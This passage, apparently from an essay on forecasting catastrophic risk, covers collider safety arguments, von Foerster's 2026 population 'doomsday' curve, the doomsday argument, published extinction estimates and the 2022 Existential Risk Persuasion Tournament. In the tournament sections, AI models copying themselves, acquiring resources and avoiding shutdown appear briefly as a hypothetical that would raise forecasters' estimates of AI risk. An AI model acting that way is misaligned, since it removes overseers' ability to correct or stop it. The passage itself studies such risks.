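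A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. One analysis of medical journals estimated that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Dar's argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Weapons physicists have made serious errors too. In 1954 Los Alamos designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, but they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. An error that large would have used up the margin of 1.6 in the atmosphere calculation if the inputs had not been so pessimistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the LHC physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which are hard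 to interpret because no human argument is that reliable.

The other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is the weak point. In the table, the calculated risk is fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

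In the last row, the possibility of error makes no difference. A physicist can fairly say that most mistakes in a safety argument leave the world as safe as before. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument RHIC had relied on for five years, and the limit they reached after fixing it was lower than Dar's. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a specific argument, nobody should assume that the chance of disaster given a flaw is very small. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think that is too bold to assume, but their objection concerns the burden of proof and is not evidence that the chance is as high as 0.15%.

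For the shuttle, this unknown had an obvious value, Feynman's 1 in 50 for mature rockets. Someone who gave the managers a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise used Feynman's figure, would have put the risk at about 1 in 500. That is 200 times the managers' estimate and much closer to the shuttle's actual failure rate. Collider disasters have no comparable record of failures from which to estimate this value.

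The physicists' best reply is that cosmic rays are independent evidence. Even if the theory that rules out a disaster is mistaken, cosmic-ray collisions still show that such disasters don't happen. Ord and colleagues accept this in principle, and praise a 2008 study of black holes by Mangano and Steven Giddings for combining arguments this way. It argues first that any black hole made at the LHC would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the earth long ago, yet the earth survives. If that is wrong as well, cosmic rays would still have made black holes that stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving ones. Any black hole able to consume the earth quickly would have destroyed these stars too, but astronomers can see that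 they are old.

If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But a single mistake could undermine all three, just as a common cause could disable all of the reactor's backup pumps. If the chance of such a mistake were 1 in 1,000, the chance that all three were flawed would be about 1 in 1,000 again. A shared mistake is less likely because the arguments draw on different evidence, the first on quantum theory and the last on the ages of stars, though all three depend on physicists being roughly right about how a black hole would behave.

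## Estimates of human extinction and collapse, 1960 to 2020

Each collider safety review covered one machine and a few ways it could go wrong. An estimate of humanity's chance of survival has to cover every danger, including those nobody has thought of. The published estimates were most often personal judgments, but some were extrapolated from a trend or derived from probability theory alone.

### The population curve that ended in 2026

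In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, named November 13, 2026, as "doomsday" in the journal Science. That date has since passed. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and extrapolated it to infinity in late 2026.

In the simplest model of unlimited growth, a population grows at a constant rate and doubles at regular intervals. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population improves its living conditions and grows faster. If the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, the population N in year t is

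N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Doubling took about 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that on this curve it would have taken five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to determine the year or the day. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says von Foerster picked the day as a joke because it was his birthday.

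The table compares the curve at the middle of each year with World Bank figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 10% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 61% too high |
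| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 16 times too high |

The actual population stayed above the curve for three decades, until the curve overtook it between 1993 and 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, in the same Newsweek article, dates the start of the curve's failure to the same point. The curve's growth rate rose from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1974, while the actual rate, which had peaked in the 1960s, fell to 1.9% at about the same time and kept falling. Comparing growth rates instead of totals could therefore have revealed the failure about twenty years sooner.

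Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to Our World in Data's *50 years ago the average woman had five children*, women had more than five children on average until 1965 and now have fewer than 2.5. The main reasons are women's better access to education and paid work, lower child mortality, and the rising cost of raising a child. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that in dozens of countries, demographers now worry about declining births instead.

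Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe the date literally and wanted to halt population growth, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children. Halting growth would have meant roughly halving the birth rate, and the rate has since fallen by about that much, mostly through parents' own choices. Luis Rocha, who discussed von Foerster's article with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and partly meant to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from a model that never changes. Many readers missed this, but the demographer Ansley Coale complained in 1961 that most of his profession took the article for a joke, and von Foerster and his coauthors told Coale to find a physicist to explain the equations, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted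 The World Is Going To End*.

The date assumed that population would keep growing as it had for two thousand years, and it came without a probability, so no scoring rule applies to it. As a population projection, the curve did well, staying within 11% of the true figure until 1998, even though its endpoint was impossible. Its decades of accuracy in the ordinary range were not evidence that it would hold at the extreme.

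### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses only a person's position in human history and doesn't extrapolate any trend. According to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently.

Gott's version, which treats the present as a random moment, works for anything with a known age. If something has lasted A years, the chance that it ends within the next Y years is

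Y / (A + Y).

Gott applied his formula to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. It gave a 50% chance that the wall would fall between 2.67 and 24 years later, and the wall fell after 20, according to Scientific American. For humanity, the formula gives a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, as Gott explains in PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*.

Gott also tested the 95% formula on the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993. *Space Longevity* reports that, with one case still open, the formula had succeeded for 295 of the other 312 (94.55%). On an arbitrary date, about 95% of leaders will be in the middle 95% of their time in office, so the test mainly confirms the arithmetic. It doesn't show that the formula is a good guide to any particular case about which more is known. For example, the formula gives a healthy one-year-old a 50% chance of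 dying within a year.

Leslie's version starts with an ordinary estimate of the danger and revises it. Suppose there are only two possibilities: "Doom Soon", in which 200 billion people will ever live, and "Doom Delayed", in which the total is 200 trillion. About 100 billion have been born so far. Someone who reasons as if they were a random pick from everyone who will ever live has a 1 in 200 billion chance of any given place in the birth order under Doom Soon, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance under Doom Delayed. Their actual place is therefore 1,000 times as likely under Doom Soon. If they had put the chance of Doom Soon at 1%, Bayes' theorem raises it to

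(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) = 91%.

The starting estimate still matters. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the same calculation would have given only 1%. *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, introduces the subject with a medical example of the same effect. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 100, someone who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of being ill.

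The main objection, which the physicist Dennis Dieks raised in 1992, is that the calculation ignores the fact that the person exists at all. If a thousand times as many people live under Doom Delayed, a given person has a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. Being alive is then evidence for the larger population. This exactly cancels the shift toward Doom Soon, whose probability falls from 91% back to 1%.

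Nick Bostrom replied with a thought experiment in which physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. By Dieks's reasoning, a philosopher could tell them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Most people find this absurd, though it is hardly stranger than concluding that humanity is probably doomed without examining any specific danger. The 2016 version that gave 0.2% a year was designed to avoid Bostrom's objection. It allows the extra observers to live elsewhere in the universe, so favoring theories with more observers has no bearing on how many will live on earth.

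The answer also depends heavily on what one counts. Gott's formula gives a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century when applied to years, but 12% when applied to births. With 100 billion past births and another 13 billion over the next century, at about 130 million a year, the chance is 13/(100 + 13). An older estimate of 60 billion past births raises it to 18%. The highest figure that Beard and colleagues mention is 20%. They note that authors could show how much depends on such choices by publishing several calculations side by side, but rarely do.

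### Judgments about the coming centuries

In *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie applies the doomsday argument to actual dangers and raises an estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13. The thousandfold shift in the example above would have raised the risk to 98%, but Leslie thought the argument was weaker if the number of future people was not yet settled. Leslie's book of the same year was more hopeful. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review in Times Higher Education, quotes it as putting the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The 30% risk that other writers usually cite comes from this figure.

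Bostrom's 2002 figure is harder to use because it has no time frame, so anyone converting it to an annual rate has to assume one. In the article that introduced the idea of an existential catastrophe, he gave his subjective opinion that it would be a mistake to put the probability of one below 25%, and that the best estimate might be much higher. He reasoned that humanity had no experience with the technologies that worried him most and could not learn from a mistake that ended it. He also gave some weight to indirect evidence, including the doomsday argument.

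Martin Rees gave even odds of survival to present civilization, not to the human species. A setback that ended this civilization could leave billions of people alive. His main worry, as in his bet with Steven Pinker, was biotechnology in the hands of a few people. His 2003 book was published under a less cautious title than he wanted. The British publisher removed the question mark from *Our Final Century?*, and the American edition became *Our Final Hour*.

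The Stern Review's 10% chance of extinction per century came from an assumed 0.1% chance per year. Nicholas Stern argued that people's welfare should not count for less just because they are born later. In his view, the only good reason to discount future welfare was that there might be nobody to enjoy it, so the discount rate should equal the annual chance of extinction. The Stern Review conceded that a 0.1% annual risk seemed high, since a species that had always faced it would be unlikely to have survived as long as humans have.

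Others then treated Stern's assumption as a finding. In 2016 two Oxford groups repeated it in a report on global catastrophic risk. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* said scientists had suggested a risk of 0.1% a year, and perhaps 0.2%, which would make a person more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who published the 2008 Oxford survey with its median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the respondents had spent days listening to talks about disasters. The survey also asked about particular dangers, and those medians add up to about 18%. The two figures agree more closely than those in the 2024 nuclear survey, where direct estimates of catastrophe were several times higher than the estimates for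 the separate steps implied.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction, permanent collapse or lasting tyranny by 2120 at 1 in 6. He gives a separate figure for each danger after discussing the evidence, but the figures are personal judgments, not the output of a model. He warns that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. They also assume that governments will respond to the dangers as they grow. Ord has said that without much of a response, the risk would be closer to 1 in 3.

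The table lists the annual rates, rounded to one digit because none of the figures is precise enough for more. The last column compares each rate for extinction or existential catastrophe with an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for extinction from natural causes.

| Estimate | Event | Published figure | Per year | Multiple of natural ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, book, 1996 | Extinction within 500 years | At least 30% | 0.07% | 60 |
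| Leslie, article, 1996 | Extinction within 500 years | 40% | 0.1% | 90 |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe, no window | At least 25% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilization by 2100 | 50% | 0.7% | Different event |
| Stern, 2006 | Extinction | 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 90 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 0.2% | 200 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 1 in 6 | 0.2% | 160 |

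The annual rates differ by a factor of ten, mostly because Rees estimated the probability of a much less severe event. The other rates differ by at most a factor of about three. They agree more closely than the models of nuclear war do, but the estimates are far from independent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which also ran the 2008 conference, and all three had read Leslie and Rees.

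The record since 1945 isn't enough to tell which estimates are more accurate either. The chance of getting through 81 years without extinction is 94% at the rate in Leslie's book and 83% at the rate from the Oxford survey, a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

### The natural rate of extinction

Humans have survived natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, for 200,000 years, which is long enough to help estimate the risk of extinction from them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record in 2019 to set the upper limit in the table. Humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and less than a one in a million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, the second of which is about 0.1% a century.

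Survivorship bias is a possible objection here, as it was for the colliders. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answered that if the natural rate were high, most observers would live early in their species' history, so a 200,000-year history would still be surprising. The lifespans of other species also suggest a low natural rate. Gott says in the PBS interview that the Neanderthals lasted 300,000 years, *Homo erectus* 1.6 million, and the average mammal species 2 million. These lifespans correspond to extinction rates between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 2 million a year.

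None of the judgments in the table could have been true of the distant past. At 0.07% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 10⁶². People who accept these estimates must therefore believe that technology has raised the risk at least sixtyfold, and most of them say so. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and the total risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. The fossil record supports only the first of these figures, because earlier humans didn't face nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

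### How the leading danger changed

In 1960 the best-known warnings were about nuclear war and population growth. Leslie still discussed nuclear war prominently in his 1996 article, along with global warming and "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume everything alive. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly by likelihood, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) first and nuclear war second. Rees was most worried about biotechnology.

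By 2008 nuclear war had fallen well below other threats in estimates of extinction risk. The median respondent to a survey in Oxford that year gave it a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 2% for an engineered pandemic and 5% each for nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.1% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics, with AI accounting for the largest share of the total risk.

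People had not necessarily come to see nuclear war as unlikely. The Oxford respondents gave a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people by 2100, but they doubted that such wars would kill everyone. As writers moved from asking about a terrible war to asking about extinction, they gave less weight to nuclear weapons and more to dangers that could spread by themselves or act with a purpose.

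Fashion may also have influenced the estimates. Shendruk, who compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, thinks they mostly reflect the anxieties of their time. Nanotechnology fits that view. It came first on Bostrom's list and tied for first in the Oxford survey, yet Ord groups it with lesser dangers, although nothing in the meantime had shown that nanotechnology weapons were impossible. Growing concern about biotechnology is harder to explain as fashion, because reading and writing DNA became far cheaper after 2003, and in 2011 laboratories made bird flu airborne, as Rees had feared was possible.

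People who published an estimate seldom published a later one that could be compared with it. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie wrote that humans might well have a good chance of surviving five centuries, and in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010) that their chances of spreading across the galaxy could not be high. The two statements are compatible, and neither replaces his earlier 30%. In 2013 Bostrom described 10% to 20% as a typical range for existential risk this century among people who had studied it. That is below his earlier 25%, but the earlier figure had no time limit, so the new range may not be a reduction. In *On the Future* (2018), Rees predicted a bumpy ride through the century. In 2024 Ord reassessed the dangers covered in *The Precipice* one at a time and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen,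 but he did not publish a new total.

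## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's often-cited figures are the judgments of one philosopher. In 2021 Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger looked for a systematic survey of many people's views on the same set of dangers. They couldn't find one, so they ran their own, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. In it, superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions) and specialists forecast the same events and tried to change each other's minds.

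### Who took part and how they earned rewards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main risk questions, so her figure of 80 cannot be right. The experts came from several fields, so few specialized in any one risk. About 30 specialists answered the main questions on AI, and 13 answered those on nuclear weapons.

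They were also an unusual sample. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* who had read the full report pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Other selection effects may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

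Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

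The organizers could reward accuracy on questions that resolved by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting, separately, how the experts and the superforecasters would answer. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, but predicted that the experts would say 3% and the superforecasters 0.4%, would have earned an almost perfect reciprocal score.

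Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had explained the logic of scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other. If the other forecasters are all trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict them is to look for it too. This fails if people collude or settle on an easy guess, so their design uses separate teams of forecasters with proven records. The tournament was less selective, since the experts had no such record.

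### The chances by 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and it counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the final median forecasts. The experts in the first row come from all fields, and those in the other rows specialize in the danger named.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
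|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The organizers left engineered pandemics out of the main tournament because their funders worried about giving dangerous people ideas. They asked about pandemics in a survey afterwards. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one. For extinction, the figures were 0.01% for an engineered pathogen and 0.0018% for a natural one.

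Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Karger took this as a sign that the groups agreed when they had a historical record to start from.

The two groups disagreed mainly over whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all, but for nuclear weapons they differed more over whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely it thought a catastrophe was to do so. For AI, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. For nuclear weapons, it is 2% and 7%, a bigger difference than the one over catastrophe itself. This fits the participants' written arguments, in which they disagreed sharply about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities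 might cause. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, and others doubted that even a global war would.

On AI, the less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that governments would keep it away from critical systems. The more worried ones expected people to hand over those systems because AI would run them more efficiently. Both groups expected AI to become very capable. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, and experts gave 2046. They disagreed much more about its effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

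The superforecasters' estimate of a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 looks too high. It works out to about 0.05% a year, the same rate that superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear survey gave for a war that kills 10 million people. The tournament's death threshold was about 80 times higher, so a catastrophe should have been much less likely than such a war, unless the danger grows a lot after 2045.

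How the organizers asked the question could also change the answers enormously. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI, between the figures for superforecasters and experts. The organizers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their odds, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. When the organizers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest figure, so they probably meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular number. The effect should be smaller for superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, and for experts, many of whom had settled views. But nobody had tested this as of 2024, and even a small fraction of the effect would matter when the two groups disagree over whether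 the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. The largest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing, because news about AI safety in those months may have reassured the experts.

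Some participants blamed the format. They argued in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details were hard to remember. Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger remembers an expert who relied on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

A follow-up study in 2023 suggests that better discussion would not have narrowed the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. They agreed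 more about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that period, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when the danger would come.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon face embarrassment for being wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimation suggests a bias. The difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks only much more capable AI will be dangerous would forecast the same way.

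### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The biggest surprises were in AI. Three questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each outcome.

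| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they were not, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four. The olympiad result alone favors the experts by a little under 4 to 1.

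The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

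The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which improved their accuracy on AI and reduced it on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

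The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. They are a poor guide to catastrophe, because the no-change rule scores very well until a catastrophe happens. The no-change rule would also have missed all four AI results. Tetlock's earlier forecasters had beaten it over 25 years on both nuclear proliferation and borders.

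Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. They did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, such as underestimating the pace of AI progress.

### Why the scores don't settle the dispute

The organizers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

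This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scores on 38 questions are a poor measure of forecasting skill. Suppose lasting skill explained a tenth of the variance in scores and luck explained the rest. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would then appear as a correlation of about 0.13 between scores and those views, which a study of 169 people would fail to detect more than half the time.

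A longer list of similar questions might not help either. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-term forecasts were similar. When both groups give the same answer, the outcome can't show which is more accurate. The forecasts of nuclear use had the same problem. Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and specialists in existential risk gave 3.3%. No such attack occurred, which favors the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

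The AI results are the best reason to think that the superforecasters' risk estimates were too low, since people who expect AI to arrive late have less reason to fear it this century. The survey after the tournament allows a rough test of this. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, where AGI means AI that can cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as deeply.

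| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The first column differs from the main results because it includes only people who answered the survey. The superforecasters' figure more than quadruples if they assume early AGI, but it is still a sixth of the experts'. Correcting the superforecasters on the speed of progress would therefore leave most of the disagreement. They would still think that people would probably keep control of AGI, a belief that no benchmark tests.

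Reciprocal scores give only weak support to the lower estimates. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting each other. Hadshar points out that they are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions. If reciprocal scores identified people with better judgment, one would also expect accurate short-range forecasters to give lower estimates, but the 2025 accuracy study found that they didn't.

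Anyone who needs a number still has to choose between the groups or use both. The economist Matt Clancy used both in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for biological catastrophes, but his results changed a lot depending on which group's figures he used. The choice of group matters less for some decisions. When participants said how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

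### What the 2030 questions can add

Many more questions resolve in 2030. For four of them, the table shows how strongly each outcome would favor one group's median forecast over another's. One depends on whether Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists.

| By the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens, favors experts by | If not, favors superforecasters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |
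| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 to 1 | 1.003 to 1 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 2 to 1 | 1.005 to 1 |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.005 to 1 |

Another four years without a disaster would barely favor the superforecasters. Only the AGI question could provide strong evidence without a disaster, but that evidence would be more about timing than danger, and the question's answer depends on one person's opinion. The 2030 results will be more useful for measuring skill because they cover five to eight years instead of two or three. They may show whether the people who forecast accurately that far ahead are more worried or less.

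Participants in the 2023 follow-up looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together by 2030. The best one they found would narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point on average. The skeptics would, however, raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, or a similar body concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave about a 1% chance that this would happen by 2030.

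## What the cases have in common and where they differ

By 2030 the tournament will have added many resolved forecasts to a record that goes back to Snow's 1960 forecast. The table lists 20 of the main forecasts resolved so far. The probabilities for reactors, the shuttle and Garwin come from compounding a published rate over the window. Scores for groups apply to their average or median forecast, unless the row is marked otherwise.

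| Estimate | Event | Window | Probability | Happened | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear weapon goes off, even by accident | 10 years | 100% | No | 1.00 | Infinite |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt in the US | 5,000 reactor-years | 22% | Yes | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| CDC's advisers, 1976, highest | Swine flu pandemic | Following winter | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| NASA managers, 1986 | Loss of a shuttle | Next 110 flights | 0.11% | Yes | 1.00 | 6.81 |
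| NASA engineers, 1986 | Loss of a shuttle | Next 110 flights | 67% | Yes | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Proliferation experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat | 25 years | 11% | No | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Non-experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat | 25 years | 18% | No | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism | 10 years | 51% | No | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Perry, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism | 10 years | 50% | No | 0.25 | 0.69 |
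| Albright, 2005 | Nuclear terrorism | 10 years | Under 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Lugar survey, 2005, mean | Nuclear attack by anyone | 10 years | 29% | No | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Medical experts, 2005 | H5N1 spreads efficiently among people | 3 years | 15% | No | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Non-medical experts, 2005 | H5N1 spreads efficiently among people | 3 years | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorism | 10 years | 29% | No | 0.08 | 0.34 |
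| Garwin, 2007, lower figure | Nuclear terrorism in a US or European city | 10 years | 65% | No | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear terrorism | To end of 2024 | 51% | No | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | 1 year | 16% | No | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | To end of 2024 | 1.5% | No | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the math olympiad | To July 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 | 3.77 |
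| Experts, 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the math olympiad | To July 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 | 2.45 |

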